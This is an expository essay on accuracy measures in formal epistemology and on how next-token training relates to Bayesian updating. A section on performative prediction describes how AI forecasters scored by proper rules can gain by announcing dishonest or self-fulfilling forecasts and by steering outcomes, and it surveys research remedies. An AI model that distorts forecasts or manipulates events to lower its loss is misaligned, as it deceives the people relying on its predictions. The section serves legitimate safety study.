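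| Score | Tom (0.1) | Harry (0.5) | Dick (0.4) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score before | 1.22 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Brier score after | 1.28 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Log loss before | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Log loss after | 1.61 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The theorem concerns only the last column, where conditionalizing improves both scores. The Brier score gets worse only if Tom is guilty, which she thought unlikely.

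Lewis and Fallis argue that ruling out a falsehood, while leaving the other credences in the same ratios, always improves accuracy. If the Brier score sometimes gets worse after such a change, they conclude, then it does not measure accuracy, and a theorem about it, which they do not dispute, cannot justify conditionalization.

Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, take a real case from physics. In 1887 the Michelson–Morley experiment ruled out the theory that the Earth moves through a stationary ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. It did not distinguish between the truth, that there is no ether, and the false theory that the Earth drags the ether along. They imagine a physicist who starts with a credence of 0.04 in the truth and 0.48 in each of the two ether theories. After the experiment she has 0.08 in the truth and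 0.92 in ether drag, and her Brier score worsens from 1.38 to 1.69. They argue that it would be strange to describe this famous experiment as an epistemic accident in which accuracy unexpectedly fell.

The worse score is easier to accept on Levinstein's practical reading, where the Brier score measures how much a person can expect to lose by acting on her credences. The physicist is now better placed to bet on whether there is an ether, but she will pay far too much for bets on ether drag. If the bets are spread evenly over the three theories and over all prices, she will lose more than before. Scientific progress may differ from being well placed for such bets, and it may also differ from accuracy.

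Jeffrey Dunn and Schoenfield have proposed giving more weight to some propositions, so that a false theory scores better if it gets important things right. This helps in the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, whose hand-washing trials in the 1840s moved opinion from the theory that bad air causes childbed fever to the theory that particles from corpses cause it. Both theories are false, but the second is right that doctors' hands carry the disease. In a reconstruction by Lewis and colleagues, this shift improves the weighted score from 3.26 to 1.96. Foucault's experiment of 1850 moved opinion from Newton's particles of light to Huygens's waves. That shift still worsens the weighted score, from 1.31 to 1.90, because each theory is half right and the weights favour neither.

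### Can one measure support both norms?

Log loss avoids the problem that the Brier score has in the detective's case, but Lewis and Fallis argue that this version of log loss cannot support the dominance argument for the probability axioms. It ignores credences in falsehoods, so someone who is certain of every proposition, including contradictory ones, gets a perfect score.

The usual repair is to add a loss of −ln(1 − x) for a credence of x in each falsehood. This version supports the argument for the axioms, but ruling out an innocent suspect can again increase the detective's loss. Suppose the first suspect is guilty and she conditionalizes on the third suspect's innocence. Her credences go from 1/13, 6/13 and 6/13 to 1/7, 6/7 and 0, and her total loss rises from 3.80 to 3.89. Lewis and Fallis conclude that no measure in the literature supports both conditionalization and the probability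 axioms.

They also prove that the problem affects a large class of measures. Suppose that losses add up across propositions, that the score is strictly proper, and that it treats truth and falsity symmetrically, so that a credence of x in a truth has the same loss as a credence of 1 − x in a falsehood. Suppose also that someone has credence 0 in the truth and 1/2 in each of two falsehoods. She then rules out one falsehood and becomes certain of the other.

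Strict propriety implies that a person with a credence of 1/2 in a proposition expects to lose less by keeping it than by moving to 1. Symmetry implies that her loss at 1/2 is the same whether the proposition is true or false, and that a credence of 1 in a truth has the same loss as a credence of 0 in a falsehood. So a credence of 1/2 in a falsehood must have a smaller loss than the average of the losses from credences of 0 and 1 in one. Two credences of 1/2 in falsehoods therefore have a smaller total loss than one credence of 0 and one of 1, so ruling out one of the falsehoods makes her score worse. If the loss varies continuously, this also happens when she starts with a tiny positive credence in the truth.

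The proof doesn't rule out an asymmetric measure that supports both the probability axioms and conditionalization, though nobody has produced a plausible one. Someone who gives up on deriving both from accuracy can still use the simple log loss and the expected-loss theorem to defend conditionalization, as long as she accepts the probability axioms for another reason, such as the betting argument.

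Schwarz conjectures instead that conditionalizing on a truth never reduces accuracy if all the possibilities left open by the evidence have equal prior credence. This is true for the Brier score. Someone who divides her credence equally among n possibilities, one of them true, has a score of 1 − 1/n. Each time she rules out a falsehood, n falls and her score improves. Her credences in the remaining possibilities stay equal as long as she changes them only by conditionalizing.

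But Schwarz does not think that rational priors are equal in this way. Someone who gives equal credence to every possible sequence of coin tosses will still give heads a probability of one half after a thousand heads in a row. To learn from experience, a person has to favour worlds where samples are representative and things are mostly as they seem. Schwarz infers that, for someone with such a prior, conditionalizing on a truth reduces accuracy only if the actual world is somewhat like a sceptic's scenario, in which appearances mislead. Such cases are therefore improbable in advance, but still possible. In the post, he was inclined to agree that these cases reveal a flaw in the popular measures, but in the discussion below it he became more sympathetic to the idea that learning a truth can reduce accuracy in unfavourable conditions.

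### Evidence that leaves one uncertain

The choice between the Brier score and log loss matters again when an experience changes a person's credences without making her certain of anything. Suppose the woman glimpses her coin in poor light, and her credence in heads rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Jeffrey proposed that she keep her conditional credences and average them with the new weights. Her credence in A is then

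0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/4 = 0.5625.

If an experience gives the members E₁, …, Eₙ of a partition new credences q₁, …, qₙ, the new credence in H is the sum of qᵢ × P(H | Eᵢ) over i = 1, …, n.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew derive a different rule from the Brier score. They tell her to choose, from the credences that put heads at 0.75, those with the lowest expected Brier score, calculated with her old credences over all four possibilities. The expected score exceeds its minimum by the squared distance from her old credences, so she should choose the closest credences that put heads at 0.75. She does this by adding the same amount to her credence in each heads possibility and subtracting the same amount from her credence in each tails possibility, stopping at zero if a credence would become negative.

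| Possibility | Before | Jeffrey's rule | Brier-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, heads | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| B, heads | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| A, tails | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.025 |
| B, tails | 0.3 | 0.1875 | 0.225 |
| **Credence in A** | **0.5** | **0.5625** | **0.5** |

The Brier-based rule has the lower expected Brier score, 0.7225 compared with 0.7266. (Leitgeb and Pettigrew report a wider gap in their own example, 39/50 for Jeffrey's rule and 35/54 for theirs, but the second figure should be 7/9.) But the rule leaves the woman's credence in coin A unchanged, which is odd because she has become more confident of heads, and heads is twice as likely with coin A.

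Levinstein, in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, gives a more dramatic example. Someone is 95 percent sure that the car behind a door is blue rather than red, and has a credence of 0.05 percent that ghosts exist. She thinks the two questions are unrelated. The door opens, and in fairly good light she becomes 99 percent sure that the car is red. Under Jeffrey's rule, her credence in ghosts doesn't change. The Brier-based rule adds 0.47 to each possibility in which the car is red, including the one with ghosts, so her credence in ghosts rises to 47 percent. If she had become certain that the car was red and had conditionalized, it would have stayed at 0.05 percent.

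Leitgeb and Pettigrew accept that their rule does not approach conditionalization as the evidence approaches certainty. In their view, learning something for certain removes possibilities, while a glimpse leaves them all open and only constrains the credences. They also note that Jeffrey's rule follows if credences conditional on each member of the partition are required to stay the same, but they think a person may or may not have reason to impose this constraint. Levinstein finds adding it ad hoc, because a person who cares about accuracy should not give up expected accuracy to preserve a pattern in her old opinions. He proves that minimizing expected log loss leads to Jeffrey's rule without any extra constraint, and concludes that we should reject the Brier score.

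That conclusion may be premature, because the fault could lie in how the two philosophers use the score. They evaluate the new credences over all the old possibilities, as though the woman had learned nothing from the glimpse about which of them is actual. Schoenfield's theorem, which compares whole plans, implies that she should conditionalize on having had the glimpse. Suppose a glimpse like this is twice as likely after heads as after tails, whichever coin it is. Conditionalizing on it then gives a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.5625 in A, the same as Jeffrey's rule, and this plan has the lowest expected loss under both the Brier score and log loss. Conditionalizing on the experience agrees with Jeffrey's rule whenever the experience bears on other matters only through the partition. However, this reply requires her to have had credences about the experience beforehand, and Jeffrey designed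 his rule for people who may have none.

### Beliefs about one's own time and place

Conditionalization also needs amending for self-locating beliefs, such as "today is Sunday", which are about the believer's own place in time or space. In *Self-Locating Belief and Updating on Learning*, Bradley imagines someone who is certain that it is Sunday and then hears the clock strike midnight. She should now believe that it is Monday, but conditionalizing can never remove a certainty. Making her slightly less certain does not help much, because the basic problem is that her belief was true and has become false, whereas ordinary learning narrows down a fixed set of possibilities.

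Schoenfield suggested that metaconditionalization would solve the problem. Bradley replies that "I learned today that it is Monday" does not remove the old belief that it is Sunday, and that "at some time I learn that it is Monday" is often too weak to be informative.

In *Changing minds in a changing world*, Schwarz defends a two-step rule similar to one Christopher Meacham had proposed. The person first moves her credence in each possibility forward to the next time she receives information, then conditionalizes on what she learns. Suppose she goes to sleep with a credence of 0.8 that it is Sunday and 0.2 that it is Monday. When she wakes, she shifts these credences to Monday and Tuesday. If she then hears a bell that rings every Tuesday morning but only on half of Mondays, her credence that it is Monday becomes 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.

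According to Schwarz's *Dynamic rationality*, this rule uniquely maximizes expected accuracy under the usual idealizations, and only people who follow it are safe from Dutch books over time. This connects to the original theorem because the truth value of "it will be Monday when I next learn something" does not change overnight. The woman can have a credence in it before she falls asleep and use it to work out how accurate her credences would be in the morning under each plan.

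Some philosophers prefer to conditionalize only on facts that do not depend on time or place, and work out self-locating beliefs afterwards. Schwarz (2015), in *Belief update across fission*, objects with an example from quantum mechanics. On the Everett interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of the universe. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/2 in this interpretation and measures a particle that will show one of two results, which she considers equally likely if only one of them occurs. Whichever result she sees, the impersonal fact that somebody sees it had a probability of 1 if Everett is right and 1/2 if not. If she conditionalizes only on this fact, her credence in the interpretation rises to 2/3 whatever the result, which violates the reflection principle. Schwarz's rule divides the credence in a branching world among its branches before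 she looks at the result. If the shares are equal, her credence in the interpretation stays at 1/2.

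## What if a belief or prediction changes what it is about?

The accuracy arguments assume that a person's credences do not affect the facts they concern. That holds for the woman with the coin, but a patient's confidence that she will recover may help her do so, and a forecast that a bank will fail may lead its customers to withdraw their money. Hilary Greaves, who proved the expected-loss theorem with David Wallace, argued in 2013 that in some such cases the pursuit of accuracy favours absurd beliefs.

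### An epistemic bribe

In one of her cases, Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each may come out to play in a minute. These ten can read Emily's mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of them will come out with a chance of 1 − x/2. That chance is one half if she is certain the child is there, and rises to 1 if her credence is 0.

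Emily needs a credence in eleven propositions, one for each child. Suppose she sets her credence that each summerhouse child will come out to the actual chance. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, calculate her expected Brier score, added up over the eleven propositions:

(1 − x)² + 10(1 − x/2)(x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

This rises steadily from 1 at x = 0 to 2.5 at x = 1. Emily is therefore most accurate overall if she denies that there is a child in front of her. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe, in which Emily gives up accuracy about one obvious truth and gains more accuracy about ten others.

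How much Emily gains by taking the bribe depends on the measure of accuracy. Under log loss, she should not lower her credence in the visible child all the way to 0, but the credence that minimizes her expected total loss over the eleven propositions is still only about 0.06. Her expected loss is then 4.16, compared with 6.93 if she is certain the child is there. Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure, one can construct a case in which taking the bribe improves expected accuracy.

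These cases break one of the expected-loss theorem's assumptions, so they do not contradict it. But the theorem was supposed to show why someone who cares about accuracy should conditionalize, and it does not show this for Emily, who cares about accuracy.

### Does rational belief aim at accuracy?

Carr gives a simpler example in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*. A yoga teacher who is never wrong tells a student that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her credence that she will do it. The student's prior credence in success, conditional on this information, is 0.5. If she conditionalizes, her credence will be 0.5 and her Brier score will be 0.25 whether she succeeds or fails. If she instead becomes certain that she will succeed, she will, and her score will be 0. It will also be 0 if she becomes certain that she will fail.

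A credence of 0.5 still comes out best in the theorem's calculation, because the calculation scores each credence in every possibility, including those in which the student does not have that credence. A credence of 1 has a loss of 0 if she succeeds and 1 if she fails, so by her present credences its expected loss is 0.5. But she knows she could not fail if she adopted that credence. Carr concludes that this expected loss cannot be the expected inaccuracy of a belief the student might have. It measures only how far an abstract assignment of numbers is from the truth.

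Carr thinks philosophers must therefore make a choice. If they take the effects of belief into account, they can say that rational belief aims at accuracy, but they must give up conditionalization and sometimes the probability axioms. Suppose the teacher says that the student will succeed if and only if her credence in success is at most 0.5. Her most accurate option is a credence of 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, with a total Brier score of 0.25. The best she can do while obeying the axioms is 0.5 in each, with a score of 0.5. Michael Caie has used cases like this to argue that rationality sometimes requires violating the axioms.

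Carr prefers to keep the axioms and conditionalization and deny that rational belief aims at accuracy. In the first handstand case, the teacher's information is symmetrical between success and failure, so a credence of 0.5 seems at least permissible. It would also be odd if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between. On this view, however, the expected-loss theorem no longer explains why anyone should conditionalize. It shows that conditionalizing minimizes expected loss, but a further argument is needed for why that matters. Carr (2019) raises the same problem for accuracy-based defences of the principle that credences should match known chances.

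### Fitting the world and changing it

Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves's cases fail to separate two things one might evaluate: the state of having certain credences and the act of adopting them. In an example they borrow from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes "butter" when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. Beliefs are like the detective's record in that their value lies in fitting the world, not in changing it.

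Suppose Emily takes the bribe. Her Brier score is 1, and she can work out that a credence of 1 in all eleven propositions would fit the world perfectly. She cannot adopt those credences and keep that fit, because if she became certain of the child in front of her, each of the others would have only an even chance of coming out. But she can recognize that some other credences fit the world better than hers do, and Konek and Levinstein think this makes her irrational. If she believes her eyes and has a credence of one half that each of the other children will come out, she cannot identify any credences that fit better. Taking the bribe may be the best action for someone who wants only accuracy, but Konek and Levinstein regard that as a practical matter.

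This verdict needs an additional principle, because under a strictly proper score anyone with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any others, and this includes Emily after she takes the bribe. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to estimate accuracy using the chances she knows, rather than her credences, when the two conflict. They concede that this principle is not fully general, because one could invent a case that rewards false beliefs about the chances.

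Carr objects that a theory that requires Emily to forgo accuracy cannot present its norms as means to accuracy. Konek and Levinstein reply that someone could give a partner exactly the present she wants by buying socks and slipping her a pill that makes her want socks. This may produce a better match than paying attention to what she already wants, but it does so in the wrong way. Similarly, they hold that conditionalizing is a good way to make credences accurate by fitting them to the world, even where manipulating the world would make them more accurate.

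This gives the quantity in the theorem a plausible meaning. It compares how well different credences would fit each way the world might be. But the handstand is still a problem. Konek and Levinstein discuss a similar case, in which a man must leap across a chasm, and they permit him any credence in success, because each one matches the chance it brings about. Conditionalization permits the student only 0.5. Carr's reply to James Joyce, who also proposed judging acts and states separately, applies here too. If the student becomes certain that she will succeed, nothing is wrong with the state she ends up in. Any fault must lie in how she got there, so judging only the resulting state cannot show that she should have conditionalized.

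### Forecasts that make themselves easier

Someone who trains an AI system on its Brier score cannot rely on the distinction between fitting the world and changing it, because the score depends only on the forecast and the outcome. The system can lower its score by predicting better or by making the outcome easier to predict. Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study this incentive problem for "oracle AI", a proposed type of system that would make forecasts without autonomously pursuing goals.

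Let f(p) be the probability of an event after the forecaster announces p. A forecast p is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is correct once announced. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the honest forecasts, because a forecaster who announces any other number does not believe it once it is announced. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists.

Suppose a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a concert will sell out, and readers hurry to buy tickets when the forecast is high. Announcing p makes the probability of selling out 0.4 + 0.4p. The only fixed point is 2/3. If we write q for the probability after the announcement, the expected Brier score is

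q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second measures the error in the forecast.

| Announced | Actual probability | Unpredictability | Error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.010 | 0.250 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.202 | 0.006 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |

The system minimizes its expected loss by announcing that the concert is certain to sell out, even though the chance of a sellout is then only 80 percent. A small exaggeration also lowers the expected loss. If the system announces 0.68 instead of 2/3, the error term rises by less than 0.0001, because it is the square of a small number, while the variance of the outcome falls by 0.0018. The same reasoning applies at any fixed point other than one half, as long as the forecast has some influence there.

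Oesterheld and colleagues prove that switching to another strictly proper score does not solve the problem in general. For any such score and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, forecasts can influence the event in a way that makes this the only fixed point, yet lets some other forecast score better. They also show that if we draw f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

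They then bound how dishonest the best forecast can be. For the Brier score, we can derive the bound by setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 1/2).

Here f′(p) is the forecast's influence, or how fast the event's probability changes as the forecast changes. If this influence never exceeds L in either direction, the best forecast is wrong by at most L/2. In the concert example L is 0.4, so the error of 0.2 is the largest the bound allows. With an influence of 0.1, the error could be at most 0.05. Under log loss, the best forecast in the concert example is about 0.82, which makes the actual probability about 0.73.

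A forecaster may also have several honest forecasts to choose from. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, an AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and customers respond to the prediction so that 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Minimizing the expected score therefore favors 0.1 and 0.9 over 0.6, but it doesn't favor a 10 percent risk of a run over a 90 percent risk.

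### Can a different score restore honesty?

Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence on the outcome is limited, one can design a proper score that makes the best forecast as close to honest as one likes. But such a score gives accuracy far more weight at some probabilities than at others, and a model trained on it might learn to predict badly where accuracy has little weight. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can reduce the worst-case error below a minimum that grows with the forecaster's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated patterns of influence. The best forecast under the Brier score was on average 0.10 away from the actual probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers.

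Sometimes a forecaster has no honest forecast to give, because announcing any probability would make it wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials order social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. If distancing always prevents a wave and nothing else does, any forecast above one half leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many. The forecaster can avoid this problem by making two conditional forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. Both are correct whatever the officials decide. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, and nothing else influences both the decision and the outcome.

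Ordinary proper scores can reward dishonesty when a forecast guides a decision. Suppose one treatment fails 50 percent of the time and another fails 90 percent of the time, and a doctor will use whichever has the lower forecast risk. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor uses the better treatment, and the expected Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. If the forecaster instead says that the better treatment always fails, but reports the other risk accurately, the doctor uses the worse treatment. The false forecast is then never scored, and the expected score falls to 0.09.

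Boeken and colleagues prove a general impossibility result for ordinary scores and propose two remedies. When the forecast informs a decision, the forecaster's reward can depend partly on how well the decision turns out. Otherwise, one can try to score only the forecast's error, excluding the unpredictability of the outcome. In the concert example, this means estimating (p − q)², which is zero only at p = 2/3. If the same announcement leads to two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, each recorded as 1 or 0, then (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals (p − q)² on average. This method needs repeated events, because one concert has only one outcome.

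Another remedy is to make forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum reward, in which one predictor gains only what another loses. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the doctor towards the treatment with the more predictable result if its rival can predict that result equally well. The paper also describes an earlier solution by Chen and colleagues, in which the decision maker sometimes chooses at random, with some chance of picking each option. That would expose the lie about the better treatment, but some patients would get the worse one.

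### Learners that take the outcome as given

The way a system learns also matters. In a related essay, Treutlein and Hudson consider a learner that treats the event's probability as fixed while it adjusts its forecast. Programmers can arrange this with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat some quantity as a constant when calculating how to change a model. If q stays constant, the slope of the expected Brier score is

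2(p − q) = 2(p − 0.4 − 0.4p) = 1.2p − 0.8.

This slope is zero only at p = 2/3. It is positive at a forecast of 1, so the learner lowers its forecast and, if it takes small enough steps, settles at 2/3. A learner that also took its influence into account would calculate a slope of 0.4p − 0.4, which is negative for every forecast below 1, so it would keep raising its forecast until it reached 1.

Ordinary gradient training behaves like the first learner. The system announces p, the concert sells out or does not, and the training program records the outcome as y = 1 or y = 0. The program then calculates the slope of (p − y)² as 2(p − y), treating y as fixed even if a different forecast would have changed it. These slopes average 2(p − q), as they would with a stop-gradient. Reinforcement learning, which tries different forecasts and favours those that earn better scores, would instead push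 the forecast towards 1. Treutlein and Hudson warn that developers could also accidentally remove the protection by comparing several learning procedures and keeping the one with the lowest total loss after deployment.

The learner can adjust its forecast in rounds rather than after every concert. Suppose the newspaper used to announce 0.5 every time, and 60 percent of concerts sold out. A model trained on those records will announce 0.6. Once the newspaper publishes that forecast, 64 percent of concerts will sell out, so a model trained on the new records will announce 0.64, and the next one 0.656. Each round removes 60 percent of the remaining distance to 2/3. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this cycle, in which deploying each retrained model changes the data again.

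Retraining does not always converge. In another of Greaves's cases, an insecure boss is more likely to promote Alice the less she expects it, so her chance of promotion is one minus her credence. A model retrained completely on each round of such data could predict 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.3 again, although one that took small steps would settle at 0.5. In the bank example, retraining leads to 0.9 from a forecast slightly above 0.6 and to 0.1 from one slightly below. The starting forecast may therefore determine whether the bank is likely to suffer a run, even though retraining does not aim for the more predictable outcome.

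Data from deployment can also mislead. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study predictions that affect the people in the training sample, the wider population, or both. In the worst case they consider, people in the sample act as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the data its developers have and fails elsewhere. They find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that firms whose predictions influence people can use that influence to steer them towards more profitable outcomes. Developers may not know how much influence a model has, and *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) develops intervention tests to detect it.

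A model trained only on historical records cannot change the outcomes in them, so trying to would not reduce its training loss. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that such a model might learn to forecast what it expects and never learn to steer events. But historical records cannot distinguish this model from one that would steer events if it could, because both would make the same forecasts about settled outcomes and have the same loss. Treutlein and Hudson accept that a model trained with the right incentives may still pursue a different objective when it makes new predictions. They think the safest oracle would forecast only what it cannot influence.

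## When does training on log loss produce Bayesian updating?

Developers first train a language model on existing text, so its predictions cannot affect the outcomes. The model uses the preceding tokens, called the context, to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Log loss scores these probabilities against the token that actually comes next. The training program, called an optimizer, then calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it.

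The predictor with the lowest possible expected log loss responds to its context just as a Bayesian would, even though the optimizer does not use Bayes' rule.

### The loss on a whole sequence

Suppose each training sequence records two tosses of one coin, which is equally likely to be of kind A (80 percent heads) or kind B (40 percent heads). The sequence doesn't record the coin's kind. The model predicts the probability of heads on the first toss, on the second toss after heads, and on the second toss after tails.

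If the model gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the first toss and 0.7 on the second, its total loss on "heads, heads" is −ln 0.6 − ln 0.7, which equals −ln 0.42. By the chain rule of probability, 0.42 is the probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence. For a sequence of any length,

−ln q(x₁) − ln q(x₂ | x₁) − … − ln q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = −ln q(x₁, …, xₙ),

where q stands for the model's probabilities. The losses on the separate tokens therefore add up to the log loss of a single forecast about the entire sequence.

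Let p(x) be the probability that the source of the training data produces the sequence x. The model's expected loss is

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)].

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable they are and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, which is never negative and is zero only if q and p agree on every sequence. So log loss is strictly proper for sequences, meaning that the expected loss is lowest only for a model that gives each sequence its true probability.

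In the coin example, "heads, heads" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.4, and each of the other three sequences has a probability of 0.2. The best prediction for heads is therefore 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 on the first toss, then 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 after heads or 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 after tails. The table compares these predictions with those of a model that ignores the first toss and one that overreacts to it, as if its credence in A had jumped to 0.9 or 0.1.

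| Model | First toss | After heads | After tails | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 1.332 |
| Ignores the first toss | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.346 |
| Overreacts | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 1.348 |

### Where Bayes' rule comes in

The woman with the coin would make the same predictions, but she would calculate them from her credence in A. After heads, her credence in A is 2/3, so she gives a second heads a probability of 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3. After tails, her credence in A is 1/4, so she gives heads a probability of 1/4 × 0.8 + 3/4 × 0.4 = 0.5.

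The two routes agree whenever the sequences come from a mixture of sources. Let π(τ) be the proportion of sequences that come from source τ. A sequence then has the probability p(x) = Σ π(τ) p(x | τ), and dividing the probability of a longer sequence by that of its beginning gives

p(next token | context) = Σ π(τ | context) p(next token | τ, context).

Here π(τ | context) is the probability of the source after conditionalizing on the context, and is proportional to π(τ) p(context | τ). Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive distribution. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) use this derivation to explain why language models can adapt to a new task from a few examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed. We should therefore expect a model with a low enough loss to update in context.

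Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that training on many related tasks turns the hard problem of Bayesian inference into an ordinary problem of fitting a function to data. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this on prediction and gambling tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They found that the trained networks behaved like Bayes-optimal agents, and that each could approximately simulate the other's internal workings. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that adaptation to context is a predictable result of next-token training, especially when the data come from a mixture of sources.

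Adaptation matters more as sequences get longer. The log loss of a model that always predicts 0.6 is about 0.086 higher per toss than that of a forecaster who can read the coin's label, or 8.6 higher over a hundred tosses. The posterior predictive gives every sequence at least half the probability that this forecaster gives it, so its total loss is never more than ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the forecaster's, however long the sequence.

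A low loss determines the model's predictions, but it need not determine any credence about which coin is in use. Suppose one coin in five in a second bag has two heads and the rest are fair. Two tosses of a coin from this bag give "heads, heads" with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and each other sequence with a probability of 0.2, just as with the first bag. A model trained on two-toss sequences could therefore be described as updating its credence in coin A or in a two-headed coin. Longer sequences would distinguish the bags, since three heads in a row have a probability of 0.288 with the first and 0.3 with the second.

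The result also does not require the data to come from separate sources. Whatever process produced the text, the lowest-loss prediction is the probability of the next token given the context, under the distribution of the training data. Predicting this way is conditionalization with that distribution as the prior.

### How this compares with Greaves and Wallace's theorem

The proof is almost the same as Greaves and Wallace's. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) holds one context fixed and notes that the expected log loss for that context is lowest at the conditional probability. We divided the problem by evidence in the same way to find the woman's best credences after heads and after tails. A set of weights corresponds to an update plan, because it determines a prediction for every possible context. But the two results differ in what fills each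 role.

| | Greaves and Wallace | Next-token training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose expectation | The agent's prior credences | The distribution of the training data |
| Who chooses the plan | The agent | The optimizer |
| What counts as evidence | The true member of a partition | The context |
| What the score measures | Credences in any propositions | Probabilities of the next token |
| Which plans compete | All available plans | Plans that some set of weights can produce |

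The first difference matters most philosophically. Greaves and Wallace show that a plan is best according to the agent's own credences, which gives the agent a reason to adopt it, whereas the training result shows that a set of weights is best judged by the training data. The network starts with random weights and need not have any prior credences with which to compare plans. The prior comes from the developers' choice of data. If 90 percent of the training sequences came from coin A, the best model would start at 0.76 instead of 0.6 and move to 0.78 after heads, even if its users later gave it equal numbers of sequences from each coin.

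The optimizer's role also changes the problem of keeping to a plan. The woman might see heads and then depart from her plan, but a trained network with fixed weights cannot depart from its plan in this way, because its weights determine its output.

The contexts of a given length form a partition, since the model receives exactly one of them. The model meets the availability condition because it gives the same probabilities whenever it receives the same context. But a context is a string of tokens, which may differ from the facts the tokens describe. For example, if the training data contain reports from the friend who says "heads" only for coin A, the lowest-loss model will assign probability 1 to coin A when it receives that word. It follows metaconditionalization, since it conditionalizes on the appearance of the word and not merely on the proposition that the coin landed heads.

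The same predictions would be optimal under any strictly proper score for the next token, not just log loss, because the argument applies to each context separately.

### When a trained model falls short of the best predictor

The result describes the predictor with the lowest loss, and a real network may not reach that loss. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for reaching it. Some setting of the weights must produce the Bayesian predictions, and training must find such a setting. A network without memory, for example, can't use the first toss to adjust its second prediction, so the best it can do is predict 0.6 every time.

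Limited data can also prevent a network from reaching the optimum. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that gives equal weight to every example in its context. The paper divides the model's shortfall from the Bayesian predictor into two parts. The first comes from the network's limited capacity and shrinks as capacity grows. The second comes from limited training data, and it shrinks with more training sequences but grows with capacity.

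A further problem arises when users give the model contexts unlike those in training. The expected loss weights each context by its probability, so rare contexts barely affect it. In the even mixture of coins, only about one sequence in 55,000 begins with twenty tails in a row, so a model could make absurd predictions after such a run with almost no effect on its training loss. If a context has zero probability, the loss does not constrain the model's response to it, just as an expected-loss argument does not constrain a person's response to evidence she gave zero credence.

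A model that conditionalizes correctly can still predict new data badly if its prior leaves out the true source of that data. Suppose the coin lands heads 10 percent of the time. The best predictor for the training data will become nearly certain that the coin is B and keep predicting heads with a probability of about 0.4, because no source in its training data fits better.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments in which Reuter and colleagues trained transformers on artificial datasets and compared their inferences with those of slower standard methods. The transformers often stayed close to the Bayesian answers even when the test data differed from the training data. The theorem does not guarantee this result, which depends on how the particular network generalizes.

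### Updating in context and changing the weights

The theorem covers only how a model responds to a prompt, not how an optimizer changes its weights, although people call both "learning." Agarwal and colleagues say they do not claim to find Bayesian inference over the weights.

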